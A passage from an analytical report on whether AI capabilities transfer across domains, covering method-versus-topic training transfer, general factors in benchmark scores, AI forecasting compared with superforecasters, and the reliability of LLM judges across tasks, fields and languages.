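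LIMO seems to have learned to work through problems step by step, which is useful in almost any field. The comparison with short solutions is imperfect because LIMO started from a much larger model. That model also already followed instructions well, and 817 training examples may have been too few to erode that ability.

### Same method or same topic?

If some training carries over, the ministry would want to know what the training material should have in common with diet studies. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, compared the effects of sharing a topic and sharing a method, using four sets of 500 problems that crossed two topics with two methods.

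| | Probability | Counting arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Finding something that never changes | Set A | Set B |
| Counting the same thing in two ways | Set C | Set D |

One method bases a proof on something that never changes. Suppose seven coins show heads and you may turn over two at a time. Each move changes the number of heads by two or not at all, so the number stays odd and can never reach zero. For the other method, suppose everyone at a party reports how many hands they shook. The reports must add up to twice the number of handshakes, because each handshake appears in two people's reports.

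To test on Set A, the researchers trained one copy of a model on Set B, which shares Set A's method, and another on Set C, which shares Set A's topic. They repeated this with each of the other sets as the test. Every set served once as the same-method training material and once as the same-topic material, so a set that was better for training couldn't determine the overall result.

Training on problems with the same method as the test problems beat training on problems with the same topic in all 20 comparisons, which covered five models and four test sets, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. A second experiment crossed number theory and geometry with two other methods, and same-method training again did better in all 20 comparisons, by an average of 14.3 points. The same-topic problems were worded more like the test problems, so superficial resemblance can't explain the advantage. For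 one of the five models, training on the same topic with a different method lowered accuracy, by an average of 6.3 points in the first experiment.

The fortress story and the tumour problem also shared a method but no topic, and most students needed a hint to see the connection. The AI models may have had an easier task. After 450 problems that all call for one method, a model may try that method on everything, and every problem in the same-method test called for it. A test that mixed the methods would show whether the models had learned when to use each one.

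The experiments used fairly small models and only mathematics, where the boundaries between methods are unusually clear. If the result extends to weighing evidence, which the experiments did not test, the best preparation for judging diet studies might be observational studies of a quite different subject, such as schooling, rather than randomized drug trials.

### A general factor in benchmark scores

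Even if training in one field does little for another, the models that are best in one field may still tend to be best in others. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) collected the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and common sense. Every pair of tests correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human intelligence tests. One general factor explained 66 per cent of the variance in the models' scores, while a general factor usually explains 40 to 50 per cent in people.

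More recent figures are as high or higher. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explains 75 per cent of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), the largest dimension explains 79 per cent of the variance among 96 versions of recent models on a leaderboard from July 2026.

Part of the difference between AI models and people comes from the tests. AI models don't get tired, so researchers can ask them thousands of questions, which leaves little noise in the scores. When Ilić and Gignac kept only the tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation fell to 0.63. Their tests were also less varied than a good human intelligence test. None measured spatial ability, and many of the questions came from a single collection.

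The general factor explains most of the variation in models' scores, but the rest is not random. Ilić and Gignac found a second factor for knowledge and reading. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied more than 4,000 models and found that a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark best described their scores.

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed a wider range of benchmarks and found that the largest dimension explained only about half the variance. Models scored higher on a weaker second dimension if they were good at using computers to carry out tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers on this dimension were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the title.

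Zhu's study comes closest to the ministry's problem of predicting performance on a new kind of work. It predicted scores on each of four benchmarks designed to resemble paid work, using scores on the other 11 benchmarks. A plain average of the other scores explained 77 per cent of the variance, nearly as much as the 81 per cent explained by a more detailed profile of three factors.

But the ministry would be choosing among the best current models, and these studies cover a much wider range. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks of different types and 0.79 between benchmarks of the same type. It warns that such figures are higher when the models' release dates are far apart. Almost any test will rank a model from 2019 below one from 2025. In Zhu's data, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. If the ministry's shortlisted models differed only half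 as much on one test as those in Zhu's data, the correlation would fall to about 0.54, under the same assumptions as in the earlier example about experts.

The factor may also be weakening. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that the largest dimension explained 92 per cent of the variance on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024. Among later models, some of which specialized in reasoning, it explained 64 per cent. But there were only four later models, so the drop could easily be due to chance in which models had complete scores.

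### Size, date and shared training

Benchmark scores may go together because larger models tend to do better across tests, rather than because skill at one task improves another. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in these scores is largely a stand-in for model size. Zhu reports that the average correlation between tests in Kearns's data fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after an adjustment for size. Hardy and colleagues linked about 40 per cent of the variance in their scores to size, and about 9 per cent to who had contributed the model.

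Developers of the newest models rarely publish their size, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. After this adjustment, the first factor explained 60 per cent of the benchmarks' shared variance, down from 75 per cent. The data were too few to rule out either no fall or a fall more than twice as large. The adjustment also removes some real improvement, since later models are better partly because their developers found better ways to train them.

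Shared training data is another possible cause. Krakauer notes that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which could make their scores correlate without any shared reasoning mechanism. But data that every model shares can't by itself explain why some models beat others on every test. The models must also differ in how much data they were trained on or how well they learned from it. A rich developer can buy more medical text, legal text and programming exercises than a poor one. Its models could then lead in all three subjects even if training on medical text didn't improve their programming.

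Epoch AI calls this kind of explanation "contingent". In the alternative, "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated. The scores would look much the same under either explanation. Epoch AI treats the Claude dimension as slight evidence for the contingent one, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming and its models weren't exceptional at advanced mathematics.

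Training experiments are better evidence, because they change one thing at a time. Rewarding models for correct mathematics also improved their answers in science, programming and medicine, so not every ability needs its own training. But apart from the planning test, the relative gains on other reasoning tasks were only about a seventh as large as those in mathematics, so reasoning ability probably carries over only in part.

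Which explanation is right matters most for work that developers haven't prepared their models for. If the deep explanation is right, the ministry can expect a model with better general scores to be better at reviewing diet studies too. If the contingent explanation is right, the model's performance on those reviews depends on whether the developer trained it on something similar, which the ministry usually can't find out. To test the two explanations, Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for and checking whether scores on it still correlate with scores on other benchmarks.

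Scores on tests of a specialized skill can still closely track general capability. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) covers 12 benchmarks that are supposed to measure understanding of the physical world. The largest dimension shared by these benchmarks correlated at 0.95 with general capability across 32 models.

### Explaining discoveries and predicting them

Most benchmarks use questions that somebody has already answered. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a test from 4,760 scientific advances that became public between January 2024 and March 2026. They asked six AI models several kinds of question about these advances and reported the results for advances that came after each model's training data.

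The models were good at choosing the mechanism behind an advance. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 picked the right approach from four options 79 per cent of the time. But it was right only 49 per cent of the time on whether an advance would happen at all, and no model did better than 53 per cent. Wu and colleagues point out that always answering "no" would have scored 57 per cent. That comparison may be unfair, because they had adjusted the models' scores to cancel out any habit of favouring one answer.

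One question was about compounds that act on the same receptor as morphine. GPT-5.4 had to predict whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a certain type strengthens pain relief in mice without worsening the effects on breathing and the heart. It answered no because such a specific finding seemed unlikely, but researchers did show this. When asked instead whether researchers would show that such compounds *don't* strengthen pain relief, GPT-5.4 rated this more likely than not, which was also wrong.

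Telling a real finding from an altered one is hard, and human scientists might not do much better. We would need to give them the same questions to find out whether this weakness is specific to AI models. GPT-5.4 was also right only about 50 per cent of the time on advances from before its training data ended, so difficulty predicting the future can't be its only problem. It may never have learned such detailed findings, or may have failed to recall them. Letting the models search for older research improved their answers, but large errors remained.

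The models also predicted that advances would come later than they did. GPT-5.4's predictions were late by an average of nine and a half months. Llama 3.3, an older model that came last at identifying mechanisms, was the most accurate on dates, with predictions only five months late. This looks more like a tendency to name earlier dates than skill. Similarly, the superforecasters' habit of expecting little change helped them on green technology and hurt them on AI.

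The study is good evidence that a model can explain how something might work without being able to predict whether it will. It is weaker evidence on whether models that are better at explaining are also better at predicting. The rank correlation between the two scores was only about 0.24, but with six models that all scored near chance on one of the tests, noise could have hidden even a strong relationship.

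### Forecasting accuracy by subject

AI models' forecasts are much better on some subjects than others. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models 150 questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, 25 on each of six subjects. GPT-5 was right on 84 per cent of the questions about geopolitics but only 52 per cent of those about sport. GPT-4.1 came first in four subjects but last in finance, where it was right on 40 per cent of the questions, compared with 56 per cent for GPT-5. That difference is just four questions out of 25, so the change in ranking is weak evidence that forecasting skill is specific to a subject.

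The study's Brier scores need even more caution. GPT-4.1 was right on 88 per cent of geopolitical questions, yet its Brier score was 0.40, worse than it would have got by always saying 50 per cent. The model may have stated its confidence in its own answer, which the scoring then treated as the probability of "yes".

Recent news improved answers to some questions and worsened answers to others. One question was whether applications to a programme called MATS would open in March. A model correctly answered yes, but after being given news items it mistook MATS for the Mid-America Trucking Show and changed its answer.

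Those models are now well behind the best. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, tested eight newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 287 questions dated 1 July 2026. They could search only for material published before that date. Here are their average results on three of the nine subjects, converted to approximate Brier scores.

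| Subject | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Health | 0.14 |
| Weather | 0.25 |
| Culture | 0.26 |
| Always saying 50 per cent | 0.25 |

The models' advantage in health may just reflect easier questions, for example if most announced drug approvals go ahead on schedule. To test whether skill carries over, we would have to check whether the same models lead in each subject, which is hard to do reliably because some subjects had as few as 13 questions.

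Models that read more pages per question gained more from search, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate model without search, but it read under one page per question and fell behind three others once all of them could search. A ranking of models can therefore change when their tools change, even if the subject stays the same.

Wang and colleagues also looked at why forecasts failed. In some cases, a model used evidence that was on the same topic as the question but about a different event, such as when it applied one coin's production schedule to another coin. A model that reviews diet studies could make the same mistake by relying on a good trial of a different supplement.

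### Have AI models caught up with superforecasters?

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters. Some of its questions come from regularly updated data such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of these systems, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

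"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". If Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41 per cent of the time. The result is consistent with parity, but also with a small real difference. The institute says its results fit parity better than AI superiority.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* compares forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024 with AI systems' answers to later questions. Because the superforecasters and the newest models had no questions in common, the institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty. It acknowledges that the comparison gets less reliable as time passes.

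Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*. It made four main objections:

- The human forecasts are a snapshot from July 2024, while the AI systems keep improving.
- The superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they normally do both better in teams.
- Many of the market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are not the kind that decision-makers ask.
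- AI systems may be copying market prices. The forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

The objection about teamwork is strong because the Good Judgment Project's experiments found that teams were more accurate than individuals. On ForecastBench, AI systems have roughly caught up with superforecasters working alone, which is a lower standard than matching teams.

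The objection that the models copy market prices is now weaker, because when Wang and colleagues blocked known prediction-market sites, the leading models still did about as well as market prices on 54 questions. The models can't have simply looked up the prices, though news articles may have mentioned some of them.

Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on American interest rates, in which an AI system only matched the market. Before the rate cut in September 2025, superforecasters put its probability at 100 per cent, the market at a little over 90, and the AI system at less than 90 for a time. The superforecasters were right, but the difference between 100 and 90 per cent on one event changes the Brier score by only 0.01. Good Judgment's claim that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions would be stronger evidence, though the company has an interest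 in the answer.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) avoids the problem of the old snapshot by using fresh human forecasts. It reports on a contest at the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 0.26 in summer 2026, a lead far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system.

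People who follow the field have changed their minds accordingly. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks AI models are close to matching the best human forecasters, though a year earlier he had written that they couldn't compete. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the results he cites also show the change. In August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest.

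Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes further and says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. He writes that nobody yet knows how this success declines on other kinds of question. One kind is the conditional question, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The ministry's questions about diet are often conditional too. It might ask how many strokes a limit on salt in bread would prevent. A model's record on elections and share prices would be weak evidence that the model could answer that question.

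## How AI judges rank in different domains

The ministry could have an AI model check other people's work, such as the reports its human reviewers write, instead of asking it about diet directly. Developers already use AI judges this way on a large scale, mostly to grade the output of other AI models, because human graders are slow and expensive. Researchers have also ranked the same judges on several kinds of work, so we can see how well a good record on one kind predicts a good record on another.

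### How an AI judge works

An AI judge is usually an ordinary language model with special instructions. *TrustJudge* (2025) gives a typical prompt, which contains a question, two candidate answers, and instructions to judge them impartially on qualities such as accuracy and depth, ignoring their order and length. The model writes a short comparison, then gives a verdict of A, B, or C for a tie. Other judges see one answer at a time and give it a score, mark it right or wrong, or check whether it meets a specific requirement. Some also get a reference answer to compare it with.

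The order of the answers sometimes affects an AI judge's verdict. Careful researchers therefore show the judge each pair twice, with the answers swapped, and count how often the verdict changes.

To validate a judge, researchers compare its verdicts with labels they trust, such as experts' decisions or the known answers to exam questions. The simplest measure is how often the two agree, but a judge can agree quite often without any skill. If 90 per cent of the answers are right, a judge that passes everything will agree with the labels 90 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

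κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judge's verdicts would match the labels if both kept their overall proportions of "right" and "wrong" but were paired at random. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an AI judge and human raters both marked GPT-4o's answers to questions about legislation.

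| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The judge and the humans agreed on 61.2 + 27.1 = 88.3 per cent of the answers. Chance agreement is 0.621 × 0.720 + 0.379 × 0.280, or about 0.553. So κ is (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553), or about 0.74.

This figure doesn't show that the judge was much too strict. It rejected 15 per cent of the answers that the humans accepted, but accepted only 3 per cent of those they rejected. κ also depends on the share of answers that were right. If the judge kept the same error rates but 95 per cent of the answers were right, κ would fall to about 0.35. A lower κ in a new domain therefore doesn't always mean that the judge has got worse.

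### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models as judges, all released between April 2024 and March 2026. Each model judged pairs of answers from three benchmarks.

- MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons between chatbot replies. The judge has to predict which reply human experts preferred, or whether they called it a tie.
- JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers to hard questions about general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. One answer in each pair is right and the other is wrong.
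- RewardBench has 2,981 pairs in which one answer is labelled as better. The pairs cover chat, safety and reasoning, and include sound and faulty proofs.

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) designed *JudgeBench* to be hard. They asked GPT-4o each question several times and kept only the questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. The two answers a judge compares therefore come from the same model and have much the same style, so the judge can't simply pick the one that sounds more professional.

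The table shows how some of the judges ranked by κ.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 13 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 20 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 18 | 18 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 7 | 6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17 | 5 | 10 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 20 | 21 | 19 |

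Llama 3.3 70B fell 15 places between MT-Bench and JudgeBench, the largest change in the study. (The paper's abstract gives the maximum as 14, but its text and list of ranks give 15.) Someone choosing by the MT-Bench results alone would have picked it over MiniMax M2.7, but on JudgeBench, Llama's κ was 0.28 and MiniMax's was 0.72.

The best judges' ranks changed much less. Norman and colleagues write that both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top three throughout, but in their figures Opus came fourth on RewardBench, only 0.001 behind third place.

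The paper doesn't report correlations between the rankings, but its published scores are enough to calculate them. The table shows them for κ and for "exact match", the plain percentage of agreement, which Norman and colleagues calculate excluding the comparisons that humans called a tie.

| Benchmarks compared | Rank correlation, κ | Rank correlation, exact match |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench and RewardBench | 0.89 | 0.88 |
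| MT-Bench and JudgeBench | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| MT-Bench and RewardBench | 0.51 | 0.73 |

These figures are rough because they come from only 21 judges. The true value behind the 0.50 correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. But the difference between 0.89 and 0.50 is large enough to need an explanation.

### Is matching human taste a separate skill?

Perhaps telling right answers from wrong ones is a different skill from predicting what people like. People often prefer a confident, well-organized answer that is wrong, so a judge that predicts their preferences well could be poor at spotting errors. But RewardBench ranks judges almost as JudgeBench does, even though it doesn't test only correctness. Many of its pairs come from chat and safety, and some of its data come from MT-Bench itself.

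Alternatively, MT-Bench may not separate the judges well. Their κ ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. The 11 judges ranked 7th to 17th on MT-Bench were all within 0.03 of one another. If chance agreement is about one third, as Norman and colleagues say, the sampling error on each score is about 0.015, so much of the order in the middle is probably due to luck.

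But luck can't explain most of the difference. The spread in scores across all 21 judges is more than twice the sampling error, which implies a reliability of roughly 0.8. Correcting for that much noise in MT-Bench only raises its correlation with JudgeBench from 0.50 to about 0.56.

Ties seem to matter more. On MT-Bench, κ includes the comparisons that experts called a tie, while exact match leaves them out. When we rank the judges by exact match, MT-Bench's ranking agrees noticeably better with those of the other two benchmarks. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 came second on RewardBench, but on MT-Bench it came 13th by κ and sixth by exact match. It was good at predicting which reply people preferred, but apparently bad at predicting when they would have no preference.

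Ties also account for most of the gap of 34 to 41 percentage points between exact match and κ on MT-Bench, which Norman and colleagues call "kappa deflation" and attribute to chance agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro's exact match was 0.85. Correcting that for a chance agreement of one third would give a κ of about 0.77, but its actual κ was 0.51. Most of the gap must arise because the two measures cover different comparisons.

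So the evidence that matching human taste is a separate skill is weaker than the correlation of 0.50 suggests. When one answer is clearly better, judges that are good at finding it on one benchmark usually are on another too. The ministry mostly cares whether a diet report is right, so it should give more weight to a judge's record on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

MT-Bench can still separate strong judges from weak ones. Tan and colleagues ran five older models on MT-Bench and JudgeBench, and the models ranked in the same order on both, apart from a tie for first place on MT-Bench. The best three scored between 79.0 and 79.5 per cent on MT-Bench, but between 52 and 64 per cent on JudgeBench. As with restriction of range, a test can rank a wide mix of judges correctly and still be little help in choosing among the best.

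### A model and its settings

These rankings apply only to the settings under which the models were tested. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the step-by-step reasoning that some models do before answering, so that all the judges would work under similar conditions. With reasoning off, the small model Qwen 3 8B came 19th on JudgeBench and last on RewardBench. But *CodeJudgeBench* (2026), which tested 26 judges on programming tasks, found that small reasoning models, including Qwen 3 8B, can outperform models of up to 70 billion parameters that don't reason.

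Qwen 3 8B also shows that a consistent judge can be biased. When Norman and colleagues repeated the same comparisons, its verdicts hardly ever changed, but it favoured one position about 69 per cent of the time. With the answers swapped, a judge without position bias would have favoured each position 50 per cent of the time.

Judges' sensitivity to the order of the answers also varies with the domain. Swapping the answers changed Llama 3.3 70B's verdict on 8 per cent of the MT-Bench pairs and 25 per cent of the JudgeBench pairs. It changed Claude Opus 4.6's verdict on 4 and 2 per cent. A weak judge may be consistent on easy questions but resort to guessing on hard ones.

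### From research reports to code

Tan and colleagues tested 15 models and model settings as judges on JudgeBench. Those that ranked higher on knowledge also tended to rank higher on coding, with a rank correlation of about 0.91. The same judge's scores on the two subjects could still differ widely. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, was right on 68 per cent of the knowledge pairs and all 42 coding pairs, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was right on 49 per cent of the knowledge pairs and 26 per cent of the coding pairs.

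Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, found the same pattern among newer models. They asked 18 judges whether a piece of work met a specific requirement, such as a rule about citing sources. Each piece was either a long research report by an AI model or a record of an AI agent writing software. Two groups of people had labelled every case independently and then settled their disagreements. Each score below averages a judge's accuracy on requirements that the work met and its accuracy on those the work failed, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

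| Judge | Research reports | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8% | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.4% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 89.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 89.3% | 70.8% |
| Human labellers | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The rank correlation between research reports and coding across all 18 judges is about 0.85, and it is still about 0.82 without the oldest model, which did badly at both. That is close to the figure for JudgeBench and RewardBench. But the four judges that scored between 89 and 90 per cent on research reports were up to 12 points apart on coding. If the ministry needed a judge that was at least 80 per cent accurate on coding, it couldn't have used their scores on reports to choose among them.

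Coding may be harder to judge because there is more to read. The coding records were about seven times as long as the reports and full of failed attempts and repairs, so the study can't show how much of the drop came from the subject rather than the length.

Rankings look less stable on tasks that have less in common. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) compared the judgments of 11 models with those of humans on 20 language datasets. GPT-4o's agreement with humans (κ) was 0.84 on whether a reply followed instructions, but 0.01 on medical safety and −0.24 on one test of whether chatbot conversations were safe. No model was best at everything, and open models beat GPT-4o at judging whether sentences were grammatical and whether summaries were good.

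In these data, κ varied more between tasks than between judges. GPT-4o's κ had a standard deviation of 0.32 across tasks, while on a typical task the standard deviation across the six models that most reliably gave usable answers was about 0.13.

Some of the low scores have causes other than poor judgment. Many models answered the medical questions with explanations instead of verdicts, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced unusable answers with random ones. People also disagreed about which conversations were safe. On the test where GPT-4o scored −0.24, a single human rater's κ with the combined human ratings was only 0.27.

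A judge's resistance to irrelevant changes may also depend on the task. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) altered the layout, wording and length of answers and checked whether four judges still marked them correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy varied least from test to test when it judged harmful content and most when it graded school essays, while Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the reverse. Each test had only about ten samples, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

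### Diet and law

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) compared an AI judge with experts in dietetics and mental health, who each chose the better of two AI answers. In dietetics, the judge agreed with the experts 64 per cent of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 75 per cent of the time. In mental health, the figures were 60 and 72 per cent. If chance agreement was 50 per cent, the dietetics figures correspond to a κ (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.28 for the judge and 0.50 for the experts.

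The results for particular qualities were quite different. The judge agreed with the mental health experts on which answer was more accurate 80 per cent of the time, but with the dietitians only 56 per cent of the time. Telling it to act as an expert raised the figure for dietetics to 67 per cent. Judges have improved a lot since 2024, so these numbers aren't a reason for the ministry to reject a current model. But they show that a judge can do well in one health field and poorly in another.

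Bavaresco and colleagues found that, where people had given graded scores, all 11 models agreed better with non-experts than with experts. They suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features, which language models also pick up easily. If so, a ministry that validated an AI judge against its office staff instead of dietitians would find higher agreement and trust the judge too much.

AI judges' results in law vary widely, and much of the variation seems to come from how much interpretation the task requires. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), a human reviewer agreed with an AI judge in all 50 sampled decisions about answers on the EU's AI Act. With only 50 cases, the judge's true error rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. The judge had also marked each answer three times, and its marks differed in two of the 50 cases. If the reviewer had seen the differing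 mark in both, agreement would have been 96 per cent.

The judge that graded answers about legislation (κ = 0.74) also had a fairly mechanical task. The human raters were two of the researchers, who had an official answer and the relevant documents and needed no legal expertise.

Free-form legal argument is harder to mark. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) found that AI judges of Thai bar-exam essays readily agreed on the mechanical part of the marking scheme but disagreed on the interpretive part. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that AI grading of a Polish qualifying exam for a national appeal board diverged substantially from the examiners' grading.

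*LEXam* (2025) seems to support the opposite conclusion. A group of AI judges marked 50 answers to law exam questions on a scale from 0 to 10. For each of three legal experts, the group's scores were closer than that expert's to the average of the other two. But the experts differed from one another by about two points on average, so this was not a demanding test. The group also had an advantage over a single expert, because combining several judges' scores evens out individual errors.

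Validating an AI judge "in law" could therefore mean very different things. A judge that can check whether an answer cites the correct article may be no good at deciding whether an argument is persuasive. Similarly, in the ministry's diet work, checking whether a report gives the correct sample size is mechanical, but deciding whether the comparison group was fair takes interpretation.

### Judging in other languages

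An AI judge can become less reliable when the language changes, even if the subject stays the same. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used AI judges in multilingual work or in languages with little training data. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language, but often not in every language they used it for. One team built a judge of dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but checked it against people only in English.

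AI judges seem to be less reliable in some languages than in others. One study in the review found that their agreement with people dropped for Bengali and Odia. Another found that GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people did when human opinions differed, especially in languages with less training data or a non-Latin script. In a third, judges' verdicts across 25 languages had an average κ of only about 0.3, and larger models weren't clearly more consistent.

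These results measure how well judges perform in each language, but not which judge is best. A model that leads in English might also lead in Bengali and still be too unreliable to use there. To test whether the ranking of judges changes between languages, researchers would need to compare the same judges against human labels in many languages, but 15 of the 33 papers used judges from only one model family.

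### Can a judge mark a question it couldn't answer?

Checking an answer can be easier than finding it when the judge can test the answer directly, just as someone who couldn't make a key can still try it in the lock. A judge that can't run such a test may have to solve the problem itself and see whether the results match.

Tan and colleagues had models solve the JudgeBench questions and also judge the pairs of answers. Overall, each model's score as a judge was close to its score as a solver, but there were large differences between subjects.

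| Model | Maths, solving | Maths, judging | Coding, solving | Coding, judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59% | 75% | 74% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61% | 66% | 88% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38% | 64% | 64% | 26% |

All three models were better at judging mathematics than at doing it. Tan and colleagues suggest this is because logical errors in mathematics are easier to spot. The models were worse at judging code than at writing it, so their coding ability would have greatly overstated their ability to review code.

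A larger study, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), tested models as both solvers and judges on nine sets of problems, from Sudoku to social science. Among 21 models, better solvers were generally more accurate judges. But they were also more likely to accept wrong answers that they or a related model had written. If a model gets 60 per cent of questions right, and 75 per cent of the answers a judge accepts are right, the judge has produced a gain of 15 points. This gain was largest when the judge came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked itself. If one company's model drafts the ministry's reports, another company's model should probably check them.

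On hard questions, some AI judges work out their own answer, get it wrong, and then reject a correct one. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that judges recognized fewer correct answers as problems got harder, while their ability to catch wrong answers showed no consistent trend. In 39 per cent of the wrongful rejections in the hardest group of problems, the judge's own solution contained a mistake.

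Other judges accept too much because they check only the material they are given. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) calls this "frame inheritance". In 35 to 70 per cent of the cases where judges wrongly accepted a computer program, depending on the models involved, they had run only the test cases supplied by the program's author or a critic. A judge of diet studies might likewise recalculate every percentage in a report and never ask whether the vegetable eaters smoked less.

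Several judges may make the same mistake. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight judges.

A reference answer helps an AI judge assess responses to questions it can't answer itself. *Enterprise AI Analysis* summarizes *No Free Labels*, in which people labelled 1,200 AI responses, including answers to finance questions. Judges did poorly on questions they couldn't answer themselves, but agreed with people much more often when given a good human-written answer. However, a judge that relies on reference answers alone gives low scores to correct answers that the references omit, according to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026).

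A judge with an answer key only has to compare two texts, so its validation score is weak evidence of how well it will do without one. The ministry can write keys for settled claims about diet, but it wants a judge mainly for the unsettled ones. Statistics also cannot fully make up for a weak judge. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it marks, correcting its bias can at most halve the number of trusted labels needed.

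### Judges trained to judge

Developers can also train a model specifically to judge, usually on examples of human preferences or on verdicts from a stronger model. These trained judges provide another test of transfer. Tan and colleagues' results include two, which the company Skywork made from Meta's Llama models. The table shows their scores on JudgeBench.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding |
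|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 38% | 46% | 45% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to judge | 51% | 54% | 73% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, original | 51% | 49% | 61% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained to judge | 56% | 55% | 73% | 48% |

Training helped both models in every subject except coding. After training, the larger model got two fewer of the 42 coding pairs right, too few to be evidence of harm. The original models may have had different instructions from the trained versions, which could explain part of the gains. But reward models, which score each answer separately instead of comparing two, show a similar pattern. Five of them were right on 64 to 84 per cent of the mathematics pairs, but four of the five did no better than guessing on coding, scoring exactly 50 per cent.

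Training a judge can improve it in several subjects at once without improving it in another. Unless we know what was in the training data, we can't tell whether the judge improved in mathematics through transfer or through practice on similar problems.

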